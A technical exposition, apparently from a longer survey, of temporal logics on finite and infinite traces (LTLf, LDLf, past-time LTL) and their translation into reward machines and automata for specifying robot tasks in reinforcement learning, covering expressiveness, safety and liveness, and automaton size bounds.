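Some formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F base means that the robot keeps returning to its base. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that G F φ on a finite trace means only that φ is true at the last step, and that F G φ means the same. A designer who copied G F base into LTLf would therefore reward a robot that wandered all day, as long as it ended up at its base. G(request → F coffee) is still useful, since it means that coffee follows every request before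 the trace ends.

Past-time LTL looks backwards from the last position. Its operators are Y ("at the previous step"), S ("since"), O ("at least once so far") and H ("at every step so far"). It suits rewards well, because a reward depends on what has already happened. The formula

office ∧ H ¬damage ∧ Y O coffee ∧ ¬Y O (office ∧ Y O coffee)

is true of exactly the histories on which the coffee machine pays 1 at the last step. The final part ensures that only the first delivery counts.

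LDLf adds regular expressions. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting now matches ρ, and that φ is true where that stretch ends. The expression ρ can use choice (+), sequence (;), repetition (*) and tests of other formulas. Every LTLf formula has an LDLf version. For example, X φ becomes "match any one step, and then φ is true".

A designer could write plain regular expressions instead, but De Giacomo and Vardi consider them too low-level for specifying tasks, partly because they have no direct way to write "not" or "and". Adding those operators makes it computationally very hard to check whether any trace matches an expression. The same check is PSPACE-complete for LDLf, as it is for LTLf.

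### Star-free and regular languages

These logics fall into two classes, each of which has several equivalent descriptions:

| Description | Star-free languages | Regular languages |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions | letters, union, sequence, complement | letters, union, sequence, repetition |
| Temporal logic | LTLf, past-time LTL | LDLf, past-time LDLf |
| Classical logic | first-order | monadic second-order |
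| Automata | counter-free | all finite automata |
| Algebra | finite monoids without groups | all finite monoids |

Star-free expressions do not use the star, which marks repetition in regular expressions. They can still describe traces of any length because they can use complement, and the complement of the empty set is the set of all traces. For example, "no damage ever" is the complement of "anything, then damage, then anything".

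In first-order logic, variables stand for positions in the trace. "Coffee and later the office" becomes "there are positions x < y with coffee at x and office at y". De Giacomo and Vardi translate LTLf into this logic one operator at a time. The converse, that LTLf can express everything first-order logic can, is harder, and they take it from a 1980 theorem by Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi, which strengthened a 1968 result by Hans Kamp. McNaughton and Papert (1971) showed that first-order logic has the same expressive power as the star-free expressions.

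Monadic second-order logic can also express "there is a set of positions such that …". A set of positions can record where an automaton is in a particular state, so a formula can describe a complete run of the automaton. Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot used this idea around 1960 to prove that the logic defines exactly the regular languages. Some newer logics define the same class. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2025) build temporal formulas from automata, and the resulting logic is exactly as expressive as monadic second-order logic.

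Past-time LTL defines the same languages as LTLf, namely the star-free ones. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), replace each past operator in a formula with its future counterpart, and the new formula is true of exactly the reversed traces. The languages match because reversing every trace in a star-free language gives another star-free language. The same replacement works for LDLf and its past-time version. However, translating a past formula into an equivalent future one, or the reverse, can produce a very long formula.

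### An even number of visits

Suppose the robot should have visited its base an even number of times. A reward machine needs two states, "even" and "odd". A step with the label base takes it from one to the other, any other step leaves it where it is, and it pays 1 whenever it ends up in "even". An LDLf formula also works:

⟨((¬base)*; base; (¬base)*; base)*; (¬base)*⟩ end

where "end" means that the trace is over.

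No LTLf formula does. To see why, consider traces on which the robot is at its base at every step, so that they differ only in length. The truth of a formula at a given position then depends only on m, the number of steps left. For every formula there is a threshold beyond which its truth value no longer changes with m:

- A bare label has the same value for every m.
- Once φ and ψ have settled, so have ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
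- X φ at m has the value that φ has at m − 1, so it settles one step later than φ.
- φ U ψ is true at m if ψ is true at m, or if φ is true at m and φ U ψ is true at m − 1. Past the thresholds of φ and ψ, it is always true if ψ is true and always false if both are false. If only φ is true, it keeps its value from m − 1.

"An even number of visits" never settles, because it is false for one step, true for two, false for three, and so on.

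A language is star-free exactly when, in its minimal automaton (the one with the fewest states), no input word moves a group of two or more states round in a cycle. For visits to the base, the one-letter word {base} swaps "even" and "odd", so the language is not star-free. The test needs the minimal automaton because a larger one can have such a cycle even when the language is star-free. For example, an automaton that switches between two accepting states at every step accepts every trace, but one accepting state is enough for that.

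*A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) lists this "counter-free" condition among the standard characterisations of LTL on finite words. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved an algebraic version in 1965. Each input word defines a function from an automaton's states to its states, and these functions form a finite monoid. A language is star-free exactly when the monoid of its minimal automaton contains no group with more than one element.

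In *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983), Pierre Wolper gave an example that looks even simpler, in which p is true at every even position and may be true or false at odd positions. On infinite traces, which were his subject, the formula p ∧ G(p → X X p) is too strong, because if p is true at one odd position, it must be true at every later odd position. Requiring p to alternate strictly with ¬p is also too strong, because it forbids p at odd positions. On finite traces, the minimal automaton needs separate states for when the next position is even and when it is odd, and a step with p swaps these two states.

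Strict alternation usually doesn't require counting, although it can appear to. Suppose the trace must alternate coffee, office, coffee, office, ending with office, with exactly one of the two labels at each step. All these traces have even length, but an LTLf formula can describe them: the trace starts with coffee, each coffee is followed immediately by office, and each office is followed immediately by coffee unless the trace ends there. The automaton has one state that expects coffee and one that expects office. No word swaps these states, because any nonempty word that is correct from one leads to failure from the other.

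This changes if both labels can hold at once. De Giacomo and Vardi list alternation of two "not necessarily disjoint" properties among the patterns LTLf cannot express. If every step has both labels, each step matches whichever label the automaton requires next, so the trace is correct exactly when its length is even.

A patrol task can also involve counting that isn't obvious from its description. Suppose a robot must repeatedly visit places A, B and C in that order, and gets a reward of 1 for each completed round, with visits out of order ignored. The word C, B, A swaps the states "waiting for B" and "waiting for C", so no LTLf formula describes when this machine gives a reward. If the robot goes round in reverse, it gets a reward on every second lap, because the machine tracks whether the number of reverse laps is odd or even. With only two places, an LTLf formula is enough, since a visit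 to A always leaves the machine waiting for B, and a visit to B always leaves it waiting for A. A three-place patrol that rewards only the first completed round is also star-free, so LTLf can express it.

The deadline argument applies here too. Every finite set of traces is star-free, so if runs last at most 500 steps, some LTLf formula expresses "an even number of visits", but no single formula works for every deadline.

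### Languages that translate into reward machines

Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format for rewards that designers write in other languages. The translation first turns each formula into a finite automaton and then adds the payments. They list the following languages:

| Language | What it can describe on finite traces |
|---|---|
| LTLf | star-free languages |
| Past-time LTL | star-free languages |
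| LDLf | regular languages |
| LTL with regular expressions | regular languages |
| Regular expressions | regular languages |
| Part of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems | whatever translates into logics such as LTLf |
| Parts of Golog, a programming language for agents | some or all regular languages |

Formulas in the safe and co-safe parts of LTL can also be translated into reward machines. These formulas describe infinite traces, but finitely many steps are enough to refute a violated safe formula or confirm a satisfied co-safe one. A learning algorithm written for reward machines therefore works for every language that can be translated this way, though the machine can be much larger than the formula.

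Brafman and colleagues use LDLf as the reward language. It can express everything that LTLf, regular expressions and the past-time logic of Bacchus and colleagues can, as well as small programs with "if" and "while". It also covers every example from a 2006 paper by Thiébaux and others, who used a future-time logic with a special symbol for "give the reward now".

### How often tasks need to count

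There doesn't seem to be a survey of how often real tasks need counting modulo a number. Brafman and colleagues list twelve reward patterns from the two earlier papers, such as rewarding a goal g only the first time it holds, or rewarding g if it comes within k steps of a command. All twelve are star-free as they write them, so none needs such counting. This is weak evidence that real tasks rarely need it, because Bacchus and colleagues worked in past-time LTL, which can express only star-free patterns.

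One of the twelve comes close to counting. It rewards g "at most once every k steps", and the expression Brafman and colleagues give for it requires at least k steps without g between one g and the next. A designer might equally mean a timer that restarts after each reward. If g then holds at every step, the machine gives a reward at steps 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on, which is counting modulo k. Rewarding every tenth parcel or every second shift involves the same kind of counting.

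Camacho and colleagues used 24 tasks in their experiments: four in an office, ten in a Minecraft-like world and ten with moving coloured balls. The robot delivers coffee or mail, patrols, builds objects from materials or touches balls, sometimes in a set order. Each task gives a reward only on completion, and none of the task descriptions requires counting modulo a number.

Examples meant to show the advantages of LDLf often don't need its extra power. Brafman and colleagues give a regular expression for "before entering a restricted area, the robot must have permission", and say it is not easy to rewrite in LTLf. But De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues give an LTLf formula for the same pattern, in which a passenger must buy a new ticket before each bus ride. The two versions agree as long as permission and entry never occur in the same step. If both occur at every step, the regular expression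 accepts traces of even length and rejects those of odd length, which is surely unintended.

Hardware design gives some contrary evidence, since two industrial specification languages, Intel's ForSpec and the standard language PSL, extend LTL with regular expressions. De Giacomo and Vardi take this as a sign of practical need. The engineers may have needed to count clock cycles, but regular expressions are also a convenient way to write long sequences that LTL could already express.

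Whether a task needs counting also depends on the labels. Suppose a robot must leave a lamp off, and one button switches the lamp on and off. If the lamp starts off, the robot must press the button an even number of times. LTLf can't express this task if the only label is "button pressed". If a label "lamp" is true whenever the lamp is on, the formula F(Last ∧ ¬lamp) expresses the task.

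## Safety, liveness and omega-regular goals on infinite traces

Some tasks have no last step. A delivery robot that works in the same building for years might have three standing orders:

- Never cause damage: G ¬damage.
- Visit the base again and again: G F base.
- Eventually stay at the base for ever: F G base.

A robot that shuttles forever between its base and the coffee machine satisfies G F base but not F G base. De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out that on finite traces both formulas mean only that the robot is at its base at the last step. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) compares the finite and infinite readings of each operator, which differ in the positions the operator ranges over.

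On a finite trace, G F base and F G base both hold exactly when the robot is at its base at the last position. G F base requires a visit to the base at or after every position. No position follows the last one, so the robot must be at its base there, and that visit also satisfies the requirement for every earlier position. F G base requires the robot to be at its base from some position to the end, and that position can be the last one.

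### Büchi automata

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a finite trace according to the state in which it stops. It never stops on an infinite trace, so a Büchi automaton uses the states it visits infinitely often instead. It is again a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), but δ(q, σ) is now a set of possible next states. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if, for some choice of next states, it visits states in F infinitely often. A set of infinite traces is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly those traces. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, mark transitions rather than states as accepting, which gives the same class of sets of traces.

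Each standing order needs only two states:

- For G ¬damage, the automaton starts in the accepting state "fine" and moves to "broken" for good at the first damage.
- For G F base, a step with base leads to the accepting state "home" and any other step leads to "away".
- For F G base, the automaton can stay in "roaming" on any step. On a step with base it may instead move to the accepting state "settled", which has no transition for a step without base.

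The first two automata are deterministic, since they never have more than one possible next state. The automaton for F G base is nondeterministic, and no deterministic Büchi automaton can replace it. To see why, suppose one did recognise F G p. Here p stands for a step with the label and n for a step without it.

1. The trace p p p … satisfies the formula, so the automaton is in an accepting state after some number of p's.
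2. Insert an n at that point and continue with p for ever. The new trace also satisfies the formula, so after some more p's the automaton is again in an accepting state.
3. Insert another n there, and repeat this without end.

The final trace contains infinitely many n's, so it violates F G p. But a deterministic automaton has only one run on each trace, so its run on this one passes through all the accepting states found along the way and the automaton accepts, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so even unlimited memory wouldn't help.

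A deterministic automaton can recognise F G base if it uses a different acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton has pairs (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of sets of states, and it accepts if, for some pair, it visits Aᵢ infinitely often and Rᵢ only finitely often. With the single pair A = {home} and R = {away}, the deterministic automaton for G F base recognises F G base instead. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise exactly the omega-regular languages (*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, 2024).

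The agent can also choose the automaton's next state along with its own action. This works for F G base, because the robot can move the automaton to "settled" once the robot is at the base and is going to stay. But the approach can fail with other automata. Suppose an automaton must move to "heads" or "tails" just before a coin toss and gets stuck if the toss comes out the other way. It accepts every trace, because one of the two moves is always right, but an agent choosing before the toss succeeds only half the time. Kazemi and colleagues therefore use "good-for-MDP" automata. In every environment, an agent's best chance of getting such an automaton to accept equals its best chance of producing a trace in the language. Every omega-regular language has such an automaton.

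### What LTL leaves out

LTL defines only the star-free omega-regular languages, for the same reason that LTLf defines only the star-free regular languages. For example, LTL cannot express Wolper's property that a label holds at every even position. A Büchi automaton for "base at every even position" needs two states, "even" and "odd", with no transition out of "even" on a step without base.

No LTL formula expresses this task. On a trace where the robot is at its base at every position except m, the task holds exactly when m is odd. Up to position m, a formula's truth value at a given position depends only on the number of steps left until m. The induction used earlier for finite traces shows that, for each formula, this value stops changing once m is far enough away. Each formula therefore has the same truth value at the start of the trace for all large enough m, while the task alternates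 between true and false as m increases.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call any set P of infinite traces a property. In terms of traces, their two definitions are:

- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning has some continuation in P.

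G ¬damage is a safety property, because once damage occurs, no continuation can satisfy the formula. G F base and F G base are liveness properties, because any finite sequence of labels can be continued with the robot at its base forever. This continuation only has to exist as a sequence of labels, so G F base is still a liveness property even if a robot that has fallen down a stairwell has no way back to its base.

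Many tasks are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the set of traces whose finite beginnings all have a continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with every trace outside S. Then S ∩ L = P, since S contains P and the other traces in L are outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning either has a continuation in P, which is also in L, or has only continuations outside S, which are all in L. The original proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets.

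The coffee task shows what the two parts look like. Let "delivered" stand for office ∧ Y O coffee, which is true when the robot is at the office and has been to the coffee machine before. "No damage until coffee is delivered, and coffee is delivered" is then

¬damage U (delivered ∧ ¬damage)

The safety part S drops the demand that the delivery ever happens. LTL writes this with the operator W ("weak until"), where φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ:

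¬damage W (delivered ∧ ¬damage)

The construction in the proof gives F(damage ∨ delivered) as the liveness part. A designer would more naturally write F delivered, and Alpern and Schneider split "until" in this way too. Either formula gives the original task when combined with the safety part. With F delivered, three traces come out as follows:

| What the robot does | Safety part | F delivered | Whole task |
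|---|---|---|---|
| delivers coffee, then breaks a vase | true | true | true |
| breaks a vase, then delivers coffee | false | true | false |
| waits at its base for ever | true | false | false |

The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. Proving a safety property means showing that every step preserves some condition, while proving a liveness property typically means finding a quantity that keeps shrinking until the good event occurs. A later paper, *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987), carries out the decomposition on Büchi automata.

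But liveness properties include more than the name suggests. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the alphabet has at least two letters. For example, G ¬damage is the intersection of the liveness properties "no damage ever, or eventually always at the base" and "no damage ever, or eventually never at the base". A trace without damage satisfies both. A trace with damage cannot, because it would have to end up both always and never at the base.

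### The Manna–Pnueli classes

G F base and F G base are both liveness properties, but only G F base has a deterministic Büchi automaton. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) separates them with a finer classification, based on how many of an infinite trace's finite prefixes must belong to a given set Φ of finite traces.

| Class | Beginnings that must be in Φ | Example |
|---|---|---|
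| Safety | all | G ¬damage |
| Guarantee | at least one | F coffee |
| Obligation | a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee | G ¬damage ∨ F base |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | G F base |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | F G base |
| Reactivity | a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence | F G ¬coffee ∨ G F office |

The reactivity formula means that if the robot fetches coffee infinitely often, it also visits the office infinitely often. G(request → F coffee) is a recurrence property because every request is eventually followed by coffee exactly when infinitely many finite prefixes of the trace end with no request outstanding.

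Negation swaps safety with guarantee and recurrence with persistence. The obligation class contains safety and guarantee, and consists of exactly the properties that are both recurrence and persistence. The reactivity class contains all the other classes.

A deterministic Büchi automaton accepts a trace when infinitely many of its prefixes lead to an accepting state, so it can recognise only recurrence properties. It can't recognise F G base, which isn't a recurrence property. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise every omega-regular language, and they accept according to which states they visit infinitely often and which only finitely often, so every omega-regular language is a reactivity property. This includes the languages that LTL can't define. One of them, "base at every even position", is a safety property because a violation is visible as soon as it occurs. *Efficient Normalization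 of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) restates a theorem that every property LTL can define has an LTL formula whose form matches the property's class.

The classes also provide a way to use finite-trace formulas on infinite traces. For both G F base and F G base, Φ can be the set of beginnings that end at the base, which is what both formulas mean in LTLf. They differ in how many beginnings must be in Φ. LTLf+ expresses this requirement with a prefix on an LTLf formula: ∀ for all beginnings, ∃ for at least one, ∀∃ for infinitely many and ∃∀ for all but finitely many. Boolean combinations of such formulas can express everything LTL can. Weinhuber and colleagues give the first translation from LTL into LTLf+.

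Manna and Pnueli's classes other than safety include properties that combine safety and liveness. The coffee task is a guarantee property, since a single beginning that ends with an undamaged delivery is enough to satisfy it, but it also has the safety part worked out above. Manna and Pnueli prove that any property in a class other than safety is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property from the same class. For the coffee task, that liveness property is F delivered.

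Most common specifications seem to be in the lower classes. Of the 55 LTL patterns that Dwyer and others collected in 1998, 37 are safety, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence, according to the documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic. These patterns come from software and hardware specifications, so the proportions may be different for robots.

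### What a monitor can report

A monitor is a program that reads the labels as they arrive. It can report failure once no continuation satisfies the task, and success once every continuation does. For G ¬damage, it reports failure at the first breakage but can never report success, because the robot might still break something later. For F coffee, it reports success at the first visit to the coffee machine and can never report failure. For the coffee delivery, it can report either one: failure if the robot breaks something before delivering, and success if it delivers first. It stays undecided forever only if the robot neither breaks nor delivers anything.

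A monitor can never reach a verdict on G F base or F G base. Whatever has happened so far, the robot could stay at its base from now on, which satisfies both formulas, or never return, which violates both. Kazemi and colleagues call a nonempty property *absolute liveness* if its traces remain in it when any finite beginning is added, and call a property *stable* if its traces remain in it when any finite beginning is removed. G F base and F G base are both stable absolute liveness properties, so no finite stretch of behaviour can show whether a trace satisfies them. This is also an obstacle to learning such goals from samples.

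A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict on a property in a higher class. For example, G F base ∧ G ¬damage is a recurrence property, and a monitor can report its failure when damage occurs, though it can't detect every failure.

A designer who needs to detect failure on a finite trace can add a deadline. "Visit the base at least once every 100 steps" is a safety property, but it is stricter than G F base. A robot whose absences from base last 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on satisfies G F base but eventually misses every fixed deadline. A robot that always heads straight for its base can also satisfy G F base and miss the deadline. If its wheels can slip at any step, then with probability 1 a series of slips will eventually keep it away for more than 100 steps.

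If the environment is finite and a robot follows a fixed policy with finite memory, someone who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can also compute the probability of success without waiting for the run to finish. With probability 1, the robot eventually enters a set of situations that it never leaves, and it visits each of them infinitely often. G F base then holds if the robot is at its base in at least one of these situations, and F G base holds if it is there in all of them.

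### Combining a goal with rewards

An omega-regular goal does not rank the runs that satisfy it. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines such a goal with a reward machine. The combined machine is a tuple (Σ, U, u₀, δ, ρ, F), where ρ gives a reward for each transition and F is a set of accepting transitions. The agent first maximises the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then looks for the highest discounted reward.

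In their main example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D, and an electrical wire hangs across the path between A and B. The robot can reach B by way of D and C and then retrace its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which destroys the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens the short way round. An ordinary reward machine that pays 1 per completed round favours the risky plan. To see this with simple numbers, suppose that neighbouring rooms are 10 steps apart, that the repair takes no time and that γ = 0.99. A safe round takes 60 steps and a short one takes 40, so the values are

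safe: 0.99⁶⁰ / (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) ≈ 1.21

risky: 0.8 × 0.99⁴⁰ / (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) ≈ 1.62

With these distances, the risky plan has the higher value for every γ between 0 and 1. Hahn and colleagues mark the transition that completes a round as accepting. The safe plan then completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1 and the risky plan with probability 0.8, so the safe plan ranks higher regardless of the rewards.

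In another of their examples, a robot must bring both mail and coffee to the office, preferably collecting the mail first so that the coffee doesn't get cold. The omega-regular goal specifies the delivery, and a reward on the machine's transitions encodes the preferred order.

Hahn and colleagues say that their machines strictly generalise both reward machines and omega-regular goals. If every transition is accepting, the machine reduces to a reward machine, and if every reward is 0, it reduces to an omega-regular goal. The combination also allows preferences that no single expected utility can represent. Ranking policies first by their probability of success and then by reward violates the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because no amount of reward can make up for even a tiny loss of probability.

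But an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step away from its base and 0 for every step there, and its goal is G F base. With γ = 0.99, it would earn 100 by never returning, but it would fail the goal. If it stays away for 1,000 steps and then remains at its base for ever, it satisfies the goal and earns about 99.996. Staying away longer always earns slightly more, so no policy that satisfies the goal earns the most. Hahn and colleagues settle for policies whose reward is as close to the upper limit as the designer likes.

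This also shows that the goal may have little influence on what the robot does in practice. One of their methods for getting a near-optimal policy is to pursue the reward alone until the remaining discounted reward is negligible, and only then pursue the goal. They suggest using their machines for a boat-racing game that rewards hitting targets, with the added goal that the boat eventually finishes the race. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, a near-optimal policy can put off finishing for as long as the discounted reward makes it worthwhile, provided the boat can keep hitting targets without losing the chance to finish.

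Kazemi and colleagues instead use the long-run average reward as the second criterion. In their version of the example, the agent collects a reward of 1 per step for k steps and then makes a detour to the required state, for an average of k/(k + 2). A finite-memory policy that visits the required state infinitely often averages less than 1. A policy that increases k after each detour also visits the state infinitely often and reaches an average of 1, but it needs unlimited memory to keep track of k.

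Hahn and colleagues tested their method on nine small problems. They translated each machine and its environment into an ordinary reward problem and solved it with Q-learning. The combined state spaces had between 6 and 1,254 states, and learning took between 0.3 and 165 seconds. The values of the learned policies matched those they computed by linear programming from the known transition probabilities. The learner kept a separate table entry for each state and action, so the tests don't show how the method would work in environments too large for such a table.

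## The length of formulas, automata and reward tables for the same task

A one-line formula can describe a task whose smallest reward machine has thousands of states. The machine's size affects learning because an agent that uses it has to learn what to do in every combination of environment state and machine state.

### Ten places in any order

Suppose the robot has to visit ten places in whatever order it likes. The LTL formula is

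F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F p₁₀

and each further place adds one short clause. A reward machine has to keep track of which places the robot has already visited. Ten places have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and the machine needs a state for each.

Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński prove in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* that the smallest Büchi automaton for visiting all k places has exactly 2ᵏ states, even if nondeterminism is allowed. Suppose a trace visits the places in some subset S, then all the others, and let q(S) be the automaton's state between the two parts on an accepting run. If q(S) = q(T) for two different subsets, the automaton also accepts the two traces formed by swapping the second parts of the traces for S and T. At least one of these misses a place, so each of the 2ᵏ subsets needs its own state.

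A designer could list a reward for every history instead of using an automaton. If the robot is at no more than one place at a time, each step has eleven possible labels (ten places and "elsewhere"), so a table for histories of 20 steps has 11²⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰ rows. Many of these histories can't occur in a real building. On a grid where moves never slip, a robot with a fixed starting cell and four actions has 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² possible histories of 20 steps. For the office grid, a Markov reward table over positions, machine states and actions has 108 × 1,024 × 4 = 442,368 rows and covers histories of any length.

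Most of the 1,024 states are needed because the places can be visited in any order. Cichoń and colleagues show that visiting ten places in a fixed order needs only 11 states. Two separate lists of five places, each in a fixed order, need 6 × 6 = 36 states.

An automaton for visiting all ten places infinitely often also needs only 11 states, although the robot can visit them in any order. The automaton waits for the first place, then the second, and so on, starting again after the tenth, and ignores visits out of turn. Each wait ends as long as the robot keeps returning to every place, but if the robot stops visiting one, the automaton eventually waits forever for that place.

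### From a formula to a deterministic automaton

The general translation from LTL to automata has three stages. The first, in Kupferman's *Automata Theory and Model Checking*, builds an alternating automaton, which can be in several states at once and accepts only if it would accept the rest of the trace from every one of them. It has about one state per subformula, so its size is proportional to the formula's length n.

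The second stage produces a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most about n·2ⁿ states, since each state has to store the whole set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The ten-place task shows that an exponential increase is sometimes unavoidable.

This automaton can still have several possible next states, for example depending on when the second half of an "until" formula will come true. A deterministic automaton has only one next state for each input, so the one built in the third stage has to track all the sets of subformulas that the earlier automaton could have reached. The number of possible collections of these sets is doubly exponential, 2^(2^O(n)), where O(n) is at most proportional to n. LTLf formulas go through the same stages and have the same upper bound.

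A small example on finite traces reaches this bound. Suppose the robot should end with a label set that has already occurred earlier in the trace:

F(¬Last ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ F(Last ∧ pᵢ)))

where ⋀ᵢ joins one clause for each label. The robot's four labels form 16 label sets. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which label set will be the last and wait for it, which takes 18 states. A reward machine has to know which of the 16 have occurred so far, because any of them might come next, so it needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states. With a fifth label, the formula gains one clause and the machine needs 2³² states, more than four billion.

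*LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same formula. Its version omits ¬Last, so it also accepts some traces in which the empty label set first appears at the end.

In 2010, Orna Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg published two families of LTL formulas that prove the doubly exponential lower bound for infinite traces. The formulas similarly require a word that follows a special marker to match one of the words before it. They are intricate enough that Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) had to correct both families when adding them to Spot.

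The increase can occur even when finitely many steps always settle whether an infinite trace belongs to the language. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that one proof of the lower bound uses such a language, which is both safe and co-safe. The same paper shows that "good-for-games" automata, which may guess only when the trace so far is enough to guess correctly, can still need doubly exponential size. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) reports that limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make only finitely many guesses, also need doubly exponential size in the worst case.

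### Formulas about the past

Past-time LTL avoids one of the two exponentials. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a past-time formula of length n has a deterministic finite automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. They replace the past operators with future ones, build the alternating automaton, and apply a 1981 theorem showing that an alternating automaton can be converted into a deterministic one for the reversed traces with a single exponential increase in states.

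There is also a more direct explanation. The current value of a past-time formula depends only on the current labels and on the values of its subformulas one step ago. For example, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous step. A machine can therefore store one bit for each subformula. The past-time formula for the coffee delivery needs three bits:

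- whether the robot has avoided damage so far
- whether it has been to the coffee machine
- whether it has already brought coffee to the office

That gives at most 8 states, and the smallest reward machine for the task has 3.

The remaining exponential is sometimes necessary. Suppose the designer wants to reward each visit to the coffee machine n steps after it happens. The formula must then say that coffee held exactly n steps before the end. In past-time logic this is coffee with n copies of Y in front of it, and the LTLf formula, F(coffee ∧ X … X Last) with n copies of X, is just as short. A reward machine has to store whether the robot was at the coffee machine on each of the last n steps, so it needs 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for n = 10 and about a million for n = 20. A deterministic finite automaton needs twice as many, because it accepts by its final state and so has to store the current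 step as well. A nondeterministic automaton needs only n + 2 states, because it can guess which visit is n steps before the end and count from there.

The reward machine can be much smaller if the robot's movements rule out most patterns of visits. If the robot can never return to the coffee machine within n steps, a timer with n + 1 states is enough.

| Formula of length n | Automaton | States in the worst case | Example that shows the growth |
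|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | alternating Büchi | O(n) | |
| LTL | nondeterministic Büchi | 2^O(n) | visit k places in any order |
| LTL | deterministic Rabin or parity | 2^(2^O(n)) | Kupferman and Rosenberg's formulas |
| LTLf | deterministic finite | 2^(2^O(n)) | the last label set has occurred before |
| Past-time LTL | deterministic finite | 2^O(n) | coffee exactly n steps before the end |

(Parity automata are another deterministic model for infinite traces.)

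The saving is lost if a designer mixes past and future operators freely, because the mixed logic contains all of LTL. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) gives asymptotically optimal translations for this logic that don't require building a nondeterministic Büchi automaton first.

### Neither LTLf nor past-time LTL is always shorter

LTLf and past-time LTL have equal expressive power, but Artale and colleagues prove that each can be exponentially shorter than the other. They start with the property "the first label set occurs again later". Writing start for ¬Y true, which holds only at the first step, a past-time formula for it is

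O(¬start ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O(start ∧ pᵢ)))

Its length is proportional to the number of labels, m. Every LTLf formula for the property is exponentially long, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose ψ is an LTLf formula for the property. LTLf only looks forward, so at any position ψ means that the label set there occurs again later.
2. G ¬ψ then means that no label set occurs twice.
3. A nondeterministic automaton for "no label set occurs twice" needs at least 2^(2^m) states. The proof is the same as for the ten places: take traces that go through the label sets in S and then all the others. If two different sets S and T shared a state, the automaton would accept a trace with a repeated label set.
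4. An LTLf formula of length n has a nondeterministic automaton with 2^O(n) states, so the length of ψ must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵐ.

The published proof uses F ψ in step 2 and mistakenly claims the doubly exponential bound for it. F ψ means that some label set occurs twice, and an automaton for this property needs only 2ᵐ + 2 states because it can guess which label set will recur. Replacing F ψ with G ¬ψ repairs the proof, so the theorem still holds.

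The other direction follows by reversing the traces. Swapping past and future operators doesn't change a formula's length, so "the last label set has occurred before" is short in LTLf and exponentially long in past-time LTL. Automaton sizes also show this, because a deterministic automaton for the property needs at least 2^(2^m) states, and a short past-time formula would give a smaller one.

A designer therefore can't avoid the doubly exponential case by first translating an LTLf formula into past-time LTL. The best translation known to De Giacomo and colleagues can make the formula triply exponentially longer, while the lower bound on this growth, from Artale and colleagues, is a single exponential. De Giacomo and colleagues recommend past-time LTL for properties that are naturally stated about the past, such as "the task is done, and the robot has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination".

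The same trade-off exists on infinite traces. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) compares LTL with PPLTL+, which applies the prefixes of LTLf+ to past-time formulas. The two logics have equal expressive power, and formulas in either can be exponentially shorter than their equivalents in the other. But computing a strategy that guarantees a formula holds takes exponentially less computation for PPLTL+ in the worst case.

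Automata can also be shorter than formulas. Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli proved in 1990 that every deterministic finite automaton for a star-free language has an equivalent past-time formula that is at most exponentially larger. Some automata require an exponential increase. For infinite traces, *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) translates counter-free deterministic automata into LTL formulas of at most triply exponential length. No earlier bound on this length had a fixed number of exponentials.

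### What the agent has to learn

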